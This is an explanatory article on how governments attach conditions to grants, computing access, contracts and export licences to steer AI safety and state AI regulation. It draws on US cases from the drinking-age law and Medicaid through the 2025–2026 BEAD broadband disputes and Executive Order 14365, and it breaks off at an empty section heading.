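# Conditional funding and access as a way to steer AI safety and AI regulation

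## What it means to attach conditions to money or access

A condition is something a recipient must do, or not do, to receive or keep a benefit. Governments use conditions to influence conduct they cannot regulate directly, or would rather not. For example, the US Congress pushed states to adopt a drinking age of 21 by withholding a share of highway money from those that set it lower. Governments can do the same with artificial intelligence (AI) because they control several things that AI developers, researchers and regulators want.

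AI safety practices are the steps developers take to keep their systems from causing serious harm through misuse, error or unintended behaviour. They include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, reporting incidents to a public authority, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). A government can make any of these practices a condition of a grant or contract. It can also use funding conditions to remove rules that require them, as the US government tried to do when it threatened to withhold broadband money from states over their AI laws.

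### Conditions and mandates

A mandate is a legal order, and anyone who disobeys it breaks the law and may face a fine or a harsher penalty. Turning down a condition only means going without the benefit. Congress wrote this difference into the U.S. Code, which defines a federal mandate as a provision that imposes "an enforceable duty" on state and local governments or the private sector, but excludes conditions of federal assistance.

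American courts treat a conditional grant much like a contract. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026), the Supreme Court expects recipients to accept the terms knowingly and voluntarily. The Court applied this strictly in *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections* (2026), in which a prisoner sued two state prison officials personally for damages under a law that protects religious exercise in prisons that take federal funds. The Court rejected the claim because the state had agreed to the funding terms but the officials had not. A recipient that breaks a condition usually loses the money, though the agency may first send a warning and allow time to comply. The agency may also reclaim past payments or bar the recipient from future ones.

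A condition is harder to distinguish from a mandate when refusing it is very expensive. Under the U.S. Code, a change counts as a mandate if Congress tightens the terms of an existing entitlement programme that pays states and localities $500 million or more a year, and they have no power to adjust their own duties under it. Another part of the Code, written for a review of existing mandates, counts every condition of federal aid as a mandate. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a condition on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, because states could not realistically refuse it.

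A government may choose a condition over an order because conditions intrude less. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026), a law review article, gives the example of a subsidy for replacing old cars. Drivers attached to their old cars may resent the subsidy, but they would presumably resent a ban on driving them far more. Money also sometimes works where an order has failed. The article gives the example of hospitals across the South, which went on segregating after a federal court ruled racial segregation unconstitutional in federally funded hospitals. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Medicare Act of 1965 then together made non-discrimination a condition of Medicare payments for elderly patients, and most hospitals desegregated within months.

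### Grants, computing power, contracts and export licences

Grants are the most familiar benefit to which governments attach conditions. In the United States, federal agencies award them to states, local governments, universities and non-profit organisations under signed agreements that set out the terms (Congressional Research Service, *Conditioning Federal Grant Awards*, 2025). Federal grants made up almost a quarter of all state and local spending in 2013, according to Pasachoff's *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes* (2014). The European Union (EU) pays its member states from common funds in a broadly similar way.

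Training an advanced AI model takes a great deal of computing power. Governments that own or pay for large computers can give university researchers and small companies time on them and attach conditions to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three properties that make computing power easier to control than data or algorithms. Large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can also restrict access to advanced chips, and the number of operations in a training run gives a rough measure of what the resulting model can do.

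In a contract, the government is the customer, and the recipient is whoever wants to sell to it. Some terms only describe what is being bought, such as gunboats for a navy. Others cover how the supplier behaves more generally, such as how it tests its models or who may use them. A supplier with many private customers can refuse terms it dislikes, but one that depends on government work mostly cannot.

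With export licences, the government forbids the export of certain goods, then permits particular sales under certain conditions. This involves no public money. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences for advanced chips. The seller usually applies, but the conditions may be aimed at the foreign buyer, who might have to secure a data centre or allow inspections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes chip export controls as already working by "conditional access".

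### Accepting and complying

A recipient first decides whether to take the offer, and later decides whether to do what it promised. These decisions are easy to confuse.

*The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2017) offers a simple rule for the first decision, developed to explain why countries hoping to join the EU adopted its laws. A government accepts the conditions if the benefit it gets from the reward (*B*) is greater than its cost of complying (*C*), or *B* > *C*.

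Besides spending money to meet a condition, a government may lose voters or coalition partners over it, or find that a powerful domestic group can block it. Recipients also value a reward less if it is years away or if they doubt it will arrive. Vague conditions lead governments to delay or to do the wrong thing. A recipient that can get something comparable elsewhere on easier terms has less reason to accept the conditions or to take a threat of exclusion seriously.

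The second decision resembles deciding whether to break a law. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gave the deterrent, as a first approximation, as the probability of punishment times its size. By this measure, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain loss of $100. Stigler was writing about laws, which the state imposes unilaterally, but the same calculation applies to promises made in return for money. If *p* is the chance that the recipient is caught and penalised, and *L* is what it would then lose, it complies when *p* × *L* > *C*.

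Suppose a government offers a state $100 million on condition that the state sets up an office to collect and investigate reports of AI incidents. Running the office properly would cost $20 million, so the state accepts.

Suppose the government's inspectors have a one-in-four chance of noticing that the office exists only on paper. When they notice, the government takes the money back only one time in five, because it dislikes public fights with states. The chance of a penalty is therefore 1/4 × 1/5, or 5%. If the penalty is repayment of the whole $100 million grant, the expected loss is $5 million, well below the $20 million cost of complying.

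| What the state does | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Refuses the grant | $0 |
| Accepts and complies | $80 million |
| Accepts and does not comply | $95 million |

On these numbers, the state signs and does nothing. A bigger grant could change that, but with the same 5% chance of a penalty, it would have to exceed $400 million before the state gained financially by complying. Firmer enforcement would be cheaper. If the government reclaimed the money every time its inspectors found a breach, the chance of a penalty would rise to 25% and the expected loss to $25 million, so the state would do better to run the office.

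Weak checks also attract states that would otherwise refuse the grant. If the office would cost a state $120 million, more than the grant, the state should refuse. But if it takes the money with no intention of complying, it too can expect to come out $95 million ahead.

Although the example is invented, real agencies have also been reluctant to punish. In 2014, Pasachoff found that US agencies rarely cut off funds to states and localities that broke grant conditions, although nobody knew how common breaches were. The reasons scholars gave included that a cut-off hurts the people the grant is meant to help, and that grant offices exist to hand out money and have little capacity for enforcement. Pasachoff thought agencies should threaten cut-offs more often, partly because other grantees would take note. Since 2025, the second Trump administration has terminated many grants and threatened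 to end others, so a recipient now has reason to think it is more likely to lose its money, at least where the president cares about the condition.

The model leaves out some of what influences governments. The EU can no longer withhold membership once a country has joined, so Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had expected the new eastern members to comply less. They mostly did not slip on single-market law, and between 2008 and 2015 most of them had better compliance records than most of the older members. This is partly because the EU could still have courts fine them, but governments may also keep following a rule out of habit and administrative routine after the original reward has gone.

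### Effectiveness, and why signing up is weak evidence of it

A condition is effective to the extent that it gets recipients to do what they would not have done otherwise. A list of signatories is not enough to establish this. Some will have signed without complying, like the state in the example, and others were already doing what the condition requires, so the money did not change their behavior. A government may also welcome a condition as an excuse for a reform it already wanted. The condition then has some effect, though less than officially claimed.

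The White House collected safety pledges from 16 AI companies in 2023 and 2024, and the results illustrate the gap between signing a pledge and keeping it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no items and searched for public evidence on each. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

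These pledges were voluntary, with no benefit attached and no penalty for breaking them, so they are evidence about unenforced promises rather than about conditions. The scores are also based only on what companies had published by the end of 2024. A company may have scored zero on weight security partly because it sensibly kept its measures secret, and some companies on the list hardly build models at all. Even a perfect score would not have shown that the pledge caused the behaviour, which is partly why Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did after signing.

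Measuring the effect properly requires comparing recipients who had different amounts at stake but were otherwise alike. *Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2009) makes such a comparison among school districts in the American South. After 1964, these districts had to begin desegregating to qualify for federal money, and from 1965 a new programme made that money substantial. Its formula multiplied the number of poor children in a district by half of what the state spent per pupil. Two equally poor districts in different states therefore stood to lose different sums, for reasons that had little to do with their attitudes to race.

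Districts with more money at risk were more likely to go beyond token desegregation, defined as having under 2% of their Black pupils in mixed schools. Each additional $100 per pupil at risk (in 2007 dollars) lowered the probability that a district stayed at the token level by more than 8 percentage points. But the districts that went further typically reached only 2% to 6%, about what the government required at the time. Cascio and colleagues estimate that getting an average district past the token level took about $1,200 per pupil, or 72% of average school spending per pupil in the South in the early 1960s. Later court orders achieved much more mixing.

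The money had an effect, but the wording of the requirement limited it. A condition that requires "a safety test" from an AI developer is likely to be limited in the same way, because when testing is costly, the developer has good reason to choose the cheapest test that qualifies.

### Legal durability

Legal durability means how well a condition survives courts, legislatures and a change of government. There are three ways for a condition to end:

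- A court strikes it down. In 2013 the Supreme Court did this to a rule that groups receiving US money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution.
- A legislature overrides it, by changing the terms of the programme or forbidding an agency to impose the condition.
- A new government withdraws it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* mentions a US rule on chip exports that tied access to verifiable compliance, and that the government dropped in May 2025.

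Who wrote a condition affects how easily it can be removed or challenged in court. A new president cannot alone repeal a condition that Congress put in a statute. An agency that adds its own condition must be able to show that Congress gave it the authority, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a challenger can sue if the agency arguably exceeded that authority. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* distinguishes conditions based on power delegated by Congress, including formal regulations, from those that officials impose at their own discretion, such as an offer not to investigate a grantee that drops a disputed programme. Officials can create discretionary conditions quickly, without public debate and sometimes in secret, and their successors can drop them just as quickly. The second Trump administration has used them so widely that scores of lawsuits have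 followed, and judges have disagreed about whether the precedents on conditions set by Congress apply to them.

Durability and effectiveness need not go together. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed binding requirements on some developers, but it did not outlast the change of government. Nobody revoked the voluntary pledges, which contained extensive commitments but had no enforcement mechanism.

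## US federal grants to states: the drinking age, Medicaid and the legal limits

American courts worked out most of the law on funding conditions in disputes between Congress and the states. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold a small share of highway money from states that did not raise their drinking age, and the Supreme Court allowed it. In 2010 Congress threatened to withhold all Medicaid money from states that did not extend the programme to more adults, and the Court ruled that this went too far. An AI condition in a federal grant to states would have to pass the tests from both cases, and further tests if an agency wrote it instead of Congress.

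### The drinking-age condition

When Prohibition ended in 1933, each state set its own drinking age, and 32 chose 21. Between 1970 and 1976, 30 states lowered theirs, around the time 18-year-olds gained the right to vote. Researchers soon linked the lower ages to more road deaths. Congress wanted a national drinking age of 21, but the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition, left alcohol largely to the states. Congress's power to impose a national age was therefore doubtful, so it used highway grants instead.

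President Reagan signed the law on 17 July 1984. From 1 October 1986, a state that still let people under 21 buy alcohol or possess it in public would lose 5% of its main highway grants, and 10% the year after. Congress first set the penalty to last two years, then made it permanent in 1986. Federal officials could check compliance just by reading each state's drinking law.

*Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* (Miron and Tetelbaum, 2009) lists the date on which each state last adopted a drinking age of 21. Nineteen states had done so before July 1984, and 43 had by the end of October 1986. Wyoming became the 50th in July 1988. Seven of the first 19 had raised their age between 1978 and early 1984, so some of the other 31 would probably have raised theirs without federal pressure.

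But several states made it clear that they raised the drinking age for the money. Colorado, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, South Dakota, Texas and West Virginia passed laws that would be repealed if the courts struck down the federal law. Texas and Kansas also allowed the lower drinking age to return once the federal penalties expired. Legislators who wanted the higher age for its own sake would have had little reason to add these clauses.

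The federal condition covered the purchase and public possession of alcohol but did not mention its sale, and Louisiana complied in the narrowest way it could. Its 1987 law banned people under 21 from buying alcohol, but bars and shops could keep selling it to 18-year-olds without penalty until the legislature closed this loophole in 1995.

### *South Dakota v. Dole* and its test

South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued the Secretary of Transportation, Elizabeth Dole, and lost 7–2 in the Supreme Court in June 1987. Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion set out the test that courts still use. John Dinan's introduction to the opinion, in Teaching American History's *South Dakota v. Dole*, lists four requirements and a separate ban on coercion.

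The spending must serve the general welfare. Courts leave this almost entirely to Congress, so it rarely decides a case.

Congress must also state the condition unambiguously, so that a state knows what it is agreeing to, a requirement lawyers call clear notice. The drinking-age law was clear because it gave a specific age and date. A condition that required a state to have "responsible AI policies" would be less likely to meet this requirement.

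Germaneness means that the condition must relate to the purpose of the grant. Rehnquist reasoned that Congress pays for highways partly so that people can travel safely between states, and that different drinking ages gave young people a reason to drive across a border to drink. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point. The National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole* excerpts her opinion, in which she argued that Congress may require the highways it pays for to be safe, but may not use the money to change state rules whose link to highways is "attenuated or tangential". She thought the drinking age was such a rule because it stops 19-year-olds from drinking even when they don't intend to drive, and does nothing about older drunk drivers, who cause most of the harm. South Dakota had not seriously contested germaneness, so the Court did not have to decide how close the link must be.

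A condition also fails if another part of the Constitution forbids it, and South Dakota argued that the Twenty-first Amendment forbade this one. Rehnquist read the rule more narrowly, to mean that Congress may not pay a state to do something unconstitutional, such as inflicting cruel punishments. A drinking age of 21 violates nobody's rights, so Congress could make it a condition of funding even if it had no power to impose one directly.

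Finally, the offer must not be so coercive that "pressure turns into compulsion". Rehnquist thought 5% of highway money was well short of that. The Court did not suggest what percentage would have been too much, as the Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole* notes.

### Whether the higher drinking age saved lives

The condition changed state laws, but it is less clear whether it achieved its purpose of reducing deaths. The federal road safety agency credits the drinking age of 21 with saving 21,887 lives up to 2002. Miron and Tetelbaum dispute this. They separate states that raised the age on their own from those that did so after the federal threat, which makes their argument relevant to funding conditions in general.

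The study used yearly traffic deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds in every state and the District of Columbia from 1976 to 2005. Its model compares each state's death rate under different drinking ages and adjusts for permanent differences between states, nationwide changes in each year, and each state's long-run trend. It also adjusts for unemployment, income, seat-belt laws, beer taxes, miles driven and drink-driving limits.

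With all states included, a drinking age of 21 was associated with about 8% fewer deaths. When Miron and Tetelbaum included only the states that adopted it in 1985 or later, the estimate fell to less than 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Leaving out just four early adopters (Illinois, Maryland, Michigan and New Jersey) cut the national estimate to 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

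Miron and Tetelbaum then followed deaths year by year. In states that raised the drinking age by the end of 1983, deaths fell by about 17% in the year of the change, but within two years the reduction shrank to about 5% and was no longer significant. In states that raised it after 1984, deaths were about 10% higher one to two years afterwards. They conclude that the changes made under federal pressure were "likely inconsequential or even counterproductive".

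One proposed explanation is that the early states raised the age because local people were angry about drunk driving. Those states may also have spent more on enforcement and passed other safety measures. States that acted for the highway money had no such reason to do more than change the statute. If so, the federal government got these states to change the law, but not to make the effort that had made it work in the early states.

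The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The margin of error around the near-zero estimate runs from roughly 8% fewer deaths to 7% more, so it does not rule out an effect as large as the national one. All the states in that group also changed their laws within about four years of each other, which leaves few states to compare them with at any one time. And it is hard to believe that a higher drinking age caused a 10% rise in deaths. More likely, something else caused the rise, since deaths in those states seem to have been increasing already.

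Other studies also suggest that access to alcohol matters. Carpenter and Dobkin, in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, compared people just under and just over 21, who differ little except in whether they can legally drink. At 21, the number of days people drank rose by 21%, the overall death rate by 9% and deaths in motor vehicle accidents by 14%. Miron and Tetelbaum reply that the same jump might appear at any legal drinking age, in which case a higher limit would only postpone the deaths.

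*Long Term Effects of Minimum Legal Drinking Age Laws*, by Kaestner and Yarnoff, found that men who could drink legally throughout the ages of 18 to 20 had about 10% more fatal accidents later in adulthood than men who could not. It found no comparable difference in how much women drank. The accident result makes it less likely that a higher drinking age merely postpones fatal accidents, at least for men.

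Some evidence also supports Congress's worry about borders. Lovenheim and Slemrod (2008), whose work Miron and Tetelbaum cite, found more deaths where places with lower and higher drinking ages were close together. A state cannot fix that problem by itself, so a uniform age might save lives even if raising the age in one state alone did little. The condition clearly changed the law in most of the 31 remaining states and probably saved some lives, but nobody has shown convincingly how many it saved in the states that raised the age only under pressure.

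### Medicaid and coercion

Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund jointly, originally covered particular groups of people on low incomes, including children, pregnant women, and elderly and disabled people. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to cover nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133% of the federal poverty line. The federal government would pay the full cost of covering newly eligible people through 2016, and then a share that would fall to 90% in 2020 and stay there. A state that refused to expand coverage could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including the money for the original groups.

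In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), seven of the nine justices found it coercive to threaten states with the loss of their existing Medicaid funding if they refused to expand the programme. Chief Justice Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". The federal government expected to pay about $3.3 trillion for the existing programme between 2010 and 2019. Medicaid made up over 20% of the average state's total budget, and federal money covered between 50% and 83% of that. States had also built administrative systems around the programme over several decades and could not quickly replace it.

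Besides the size of the threat, Roberts objected that Congress was using money for the existing Medicaid programme to force states into the expansion, which he treated as in effect a new programme. The original law reserved the right to amend the programme, but in his view no state could have foreseen so large a change. The coercion objection here overlaps with the requirement of clear notice, since states had come to depend on the money before they learned of the condition.

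Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sotomayor, disagreed. She pointed out that Congress could have repealed Medicaid and then offered the states a larger version on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. She found it odd that the Constitution should stop Congress from doing the same thing in one step. This is a good objection to the distinction between old and new programmes, but repealing Medicaid would have been far harder politically than amending it, and that difficulty gives states some protection.

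Roberts compared the two threats as shares of state budgets. The highway money at stake in *Dole* was less than 0.5% of South Dakota's budget, while the Medicaid money was more than 10% of the average state's budget.

| | Drinking age | Medicaid expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Money at risk | 5% of main highway grants, then 10% | All federal Medicaid money |
| Share of state budget | Under 0.5% (South Dakota) | Over 10% (average state) |
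| Supreme Court | Upheld, 7–2 | Coercive, 7–2 |
| What states did | All 31 remaining states complied by 1988 | 24 expanded in January 2014 and 40 by the end of 2023, with no threat to their existing money |

Roberts declined to say where between these figures the limit falls, and the Court has not said since. The drinking age example suggests that Congress seldom needs to threaten an amount close to the limit. Threatening less than 1% of a state's budget was enough to get even the reluctant states to raise their drinking age, partly because doing so costs a state government very little.

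The Court left the expansion in place but barred the federal government from taking existing Medicaid money away from states that refused to join. When the expansion began on 1 January 2014, 24 states and the District of Columbia took part. The other 26 states did not, although the federal government offered to pay the full cost at first. Their leaders mostly opposed the Affordable Care Act, and some doubted that Congress would keep paying its share. By the end of 2023, 40 states had joined and ten, including Texas and Florida, had not. In seven of the 40, including South Dakota, voters approved the expansion by ballot measure, in most cases after the legislature had refused.

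When offered generous funding without a threat, about half the states joined at once and most had joined within ten years. The original threat would probably have made nearly all of them join immediately, but it was unlawful because it put so much pressure on them.

### Conditions that agencies add

Congress wrote the condition in both these cases. An agency that adds its own condition also needs authority from Congress. Without that authority, the condition could be invalid even if it is clear, germane and mild.

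In 2025 the Department of Transportation began requiring every state that took its grants to cooperate with federal immigration enforcement. Twenty states sued in the U.S. District Court in Rhode Island, which temporarily blocked the condition on 19 June, the day before some of them had to apply for grants. Chief Judge John McConnell ruled for the states on 4 November in a *Memorandum and Order* (2025). He described the central question as whether the executive could use all federal transport funding, worth billions of dollars, to compel help with immigration enforcement.

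*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) lists three grounds for the ruling, the first being that the department had exceeded its powers under the laws that created the grants. In a passage quoted in FreightWaves' *Judge rejects DOT's immigration enforcement tie*, McConnell wrote that Congress could have tried to tie transport money to immigration enforcement. He found no clear sign that it had.

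The second ground was the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious" under the Act. According to Land Line's *Immigration enforcement can't be tied to DOT funding, court says*, McConnell faulted the department for not explaining how states were supposed to cooperate. The third ground was the Spending Clause. McConnell applied the germaneness requirement from *Dole* and found that the condition was "not at all reasonably related" to the transport grants.

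The law firm Kaplan Kirsch notes that the judge removed the condition from all the department's grant agreements, including those of recipients that had not sued, and permanently barred the department from enforcing it against the 20 states. The government filed a notice of appeal on 2 January 2026. The federal appeals court dismissed the appeal three weeks later, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOT Terms and Conditions*, but the construction magazine ENR reported that no appeal ever reached that court's docket. Either way, the ruling stands, but other judges are free to disagree with it because no higher court reviewed it.

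The first ground will be weaker in some programmes than in others. Bullock estimates that the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, over a quarter of it in discretionary grants, where an agency has some choice about who gets the money. Some grant statutes leave the agency so much discretion that it may be able to refuse a grant for almost any reason, while others set a formula and leave it little discretion. The AI condition on broadband funds raises the same question of authority, because it came from an executive order and not from Congress.

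### Which court can give the money back

Before 2025, a recipient that lost a grant would normally have sued under the Administrative Procedure Act and asked a federal district court to order the payments to resume. Two Supreme Court orders that year made it much harder to get payments restored this way.

The orders rest on the Tucker Act, an 1887 law that sends most contract claims against the federal government to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court in Washington. In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), eight states had persuaded a district judge to restore teacher-training grants, with about $65 million still at stake. The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the order. The majority thought the judge had probably been enforcing a contract to pay money, so the claim belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

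*National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (August 2025) concerned research grants worth about $783 million. The agency had ended them under new internal guidance that ruled out certain subjects, including some work on diversity and gender. A district judge found both the guidance and the terminations unlawful. The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the part of the ruling that restored the grants, and a different five-to-four majority left in place the part that rejected the guidance. Justice Barrett, the only member of both majorities, concluded that a recipient may challenge a policy in a district court but has to seek money under a terminated grant in the Court of Federal Claims.

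For most recipients, that court is a poor substitute. It can award money, but with narrow exceptions it cannot order an agency to reinstate a grant or drop a condition. It does not hear claims under the Administrative Procedure Act or most constitutional claims, so the recipient has to prove a breach of contract. The government may argue that a grant is not the kind of contract the court enforces. Another statute prevents the court from hearing a claim while the recipient is suing over the same facts in a different court, so the recipient may have to pursue one case after the other. By the time a university or state office wins damages, it may have laid off the staff the grant was paying for.

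The Court issued both orders as emergency rulings, without full argument, but it expects lower courts to follow them in similar cases. The orders leave recipients more room to challenge a condition if they act early. The states in the Rhode Island case sued before the application deadline and asked the court to remove a term from their agreements, not to order payment of a debt. A recipient that signs, breaks the condition and then loses its money is in a much worse position, so cautious recipients have a reason to obey a condition even when they think it is illegal.

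### The 2026 proposal to rewrite the grant rules

The general rules on how agencies manage grants, in Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, give recipients some of their protection. On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget and 41 other agencies proposed to rewrite these rules. The proposal, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), docket OMB-2026-0034, gives the need for more oversight as the main reason. It argues that grants often served a "woke" agenda between 2021 and 2024, and its examples of waste include AI tools for censoring social media.

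The most important change for conditional funding concerns termination. Existing rules let an agency end an award, as far as the law permits, if it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The administration has already used such clauses to end grants worth billions of dollars. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), the new text would let an agency end or suspend an award whenever it decides that doing so is in the agency's interest. Agencies would have to include the termination clause in their grant agreements unless an exception applied.

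The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) compares the clause to one in government purchasing contracts that allows termination "for convenience". A supplier terminated this way can generally recover its costs so far but not its expected profit. In a grant, such a clause would make it harder for the recipient to win in the Court of Federal Claims, because an agency that uses a power written into the agreement has not obviously breached it.

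It could also change how recipients respond to conditions. A threat to withdraw money works best if recipients who comply can expect to keep it. If an agency may end any award at will, complying with the written terms protects recipients less, and they have more reason to guess what else the administration wants and do that too.

The proposal would also require senior appointees to review applications before an agency made an award, and discretionary awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable. Future changes by the budget office would apply automatically to all participating agencies. The rules would still rank below statutes, so they could not authorize an agency to impose a condition that Congress had ruled out.

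The proposal drew almost half a million responses, and opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). The budget office had aimed to bring the rule into force on 1 October 2026, but Congress blocked it in Section 157 of the Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027, a stopgap funding law. The section forbids the government to issue or finalise the rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December 2026. The Senate passed the act by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). President Trump signed it on 2 September because it also kept the government open. Agencies may still end grants under the existing rules in the meantime.

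In mid-November Congress had not yet decided whether to continue the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block…* (2026). The American Institute of Biological Sciences' *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) asked scientists to write to their members of Congress. Another campaign page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warned that none of the proposed funding bills would extend the block. Unless Congress extends it, the budget office can issue the rule from 12 December.

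## Broadband money and state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

The federal government has twice tried to use broadband grants to stop states from regulating AI. In June 2025 Republican senators attached a ten-year pause on state AI laws to new broadband money, but the full Senate removed the pause. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to deny leftover broadband money to states whose AI laws it considered "onerous". Commerce appears never to have written the rule that would do this, but legislators in at least three states dropped or stalled AI bills because they feared losing the money.

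### How $21 billion came to be left over

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) in November 2021 and gave it $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs it. NTIA's *BEAD FAQs v23* (2026) defines a location as unserved if it cannot get reliable service with downloads of at least 25 megabits per second and uploads of at least 3.

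Congress also set the formula for dividing the money. Each state gets at least $100 million, and most of the rest is allocated by each state's share of the country's unserved locations. NTIA announced the allotments in June 2023. Utah's was $317 million, while Texas could receive up to $3.3 billion. A state with money left after paying for networks could propose what the programme calls non-deployment uses, such as teaching digital skills or helping people afford a computer.

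NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (June 2025) dropped the Biden administration's instruction that states prefer fibre-optic cable. States now had to take the lowest bid, even from a satellite company, and had 90 days to choose their builders again. NTIA also withdrew the approvals it had already given for non-deployment spending.

According to Quinn's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026), Missouri had $1.7 billion to spend. Its final plan cost $814 million and covered more than 200,000 locations, about 12% of them by satellite, so roughly $900 million remained. NTIA's *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved* (2026) estimated the national savings at $21 billion.

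States regarded the leftover money as theirs. Missouri representative Louis Riggs told a committee, "They call it savings. I call it theft." But the states could not spend it without new permission from NTIA, and in November 2025 Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa filed a bill to return all of it to the Treasury. The administration could therefore threaten to withhold this money without interrupting any network already under construction.

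### The ten-year pause in the 2025 budget bill

The first attempt came before anyone knew how much broadband money would be left over. Trump wanted a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the tax and spending bill that Republicans called the Big Beautiful Bill. The bill was moving through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but generally allows only provisions that affect spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws would have been hard to fit within that rule, and a funding condition was easier.

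Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed adding $500 million to BEAD. States that took the money would have to certify that for ten years they would not enforce any law that "limits, restricts, or otherwise regulates" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the term "automated decision systems" was broad enough to cover ordinary statistical modelling, so the condition might stop states from overseeing insurance algorithms or self-driving vehicles.

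The two senators disagreed about how much money the condition put at risk. Cruz described it as voluntary and said it applied only to the new $500 million. An even split among the 56 states and territories would give each about $9 million, which a state that wanted to keep its AI laws could easily turn down. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the condition, as written, applied to all $42.45 billion.

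Her argument depended on the word "obligate", which in federal budgeting means to legally commit money. NTIA had already obligated BEAD money to the states, but no state had yet obligated any of it to the companies that would build the networks. The bill blocked further obligations under "this section", which she read as the entire BEAD statute.

Cantwell used the example of Utah, which already had laws requiring businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. She argued that even if Utah asked for none of the new money, it could not pass its $317 million on to builders until it certified that it would stop enforcing those laws. NTIA would also gain the power to take that money back and reissue it with the AI condition attached. If Utah still refused, the money could go only to states that had certified.

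The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also concluded that the text gave NTIA ways to put a state's full allotment at risk. Bullock later said the final drafts endangered existing BEAD money, but only in states that accepted a share of the new $500 million. On that reading, Utah could have protected its $317 million by declining about $9 million.

Accepting the money might also have been hard to reverse. Bullock and Arnold, in *The AI Moratorium*, noted that the text did not make loss of funding the only penalty for breaking the promise. Courts had let private companies sue to block state laws under a similarly worded airline statute. An AI company might therefore have sued a state that took the money and kept enforcing its AI laws, and the condition would then have worked much like a mandate.

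On the night of 30 June 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, so it never had to decide who was right. Gross, Shutt and Murray (2025), in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*, reported that the idea had steadily lost support among federal and state lawmakers, state officials and advocacy groups in the seven weeks since its introduction.

### Executive Order 14365

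On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law. This one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and directed other agencies to look for ways to withhold money from those states.

Section 4 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a review of state AI laws identifying the "onerous" ones. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the review had to include laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to report information. The only state law the order named was Colorado's AI Act, which required developers and users of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A draft leaked in November had also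 criticised California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans. The final order omitted that criticism, but Bullock still thought SB 53 was a probable target.

Section 5(a) required Commerce to issue a notice by the same date making states with onerous laws ineligible for BEAD non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

Section 5(b) went much further. It directed every federal agency, with no deadline, to review its discretionary grants in consultation with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. Agencies were to consider limiting these grants to states that passed no conflicting AI law or agreed not to enforce an existing one while the grant lasted. Discretionary grants to state and local governments come to more than $250 billion a year, over ten times the leftover BEAD money.

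Officials could check compliance by reading state laws, as they did with the drinking age. But states knew in 1984 which age they had to adopt, while in 2026 they could not know which AI laws the Commerce Department would object to until the department published its list. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children or prevent fraud, but the order's only written exception for child safety applies to the proposals it directs officials to prepare for Congress, not to the funding conditions.

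### The missed deadlines

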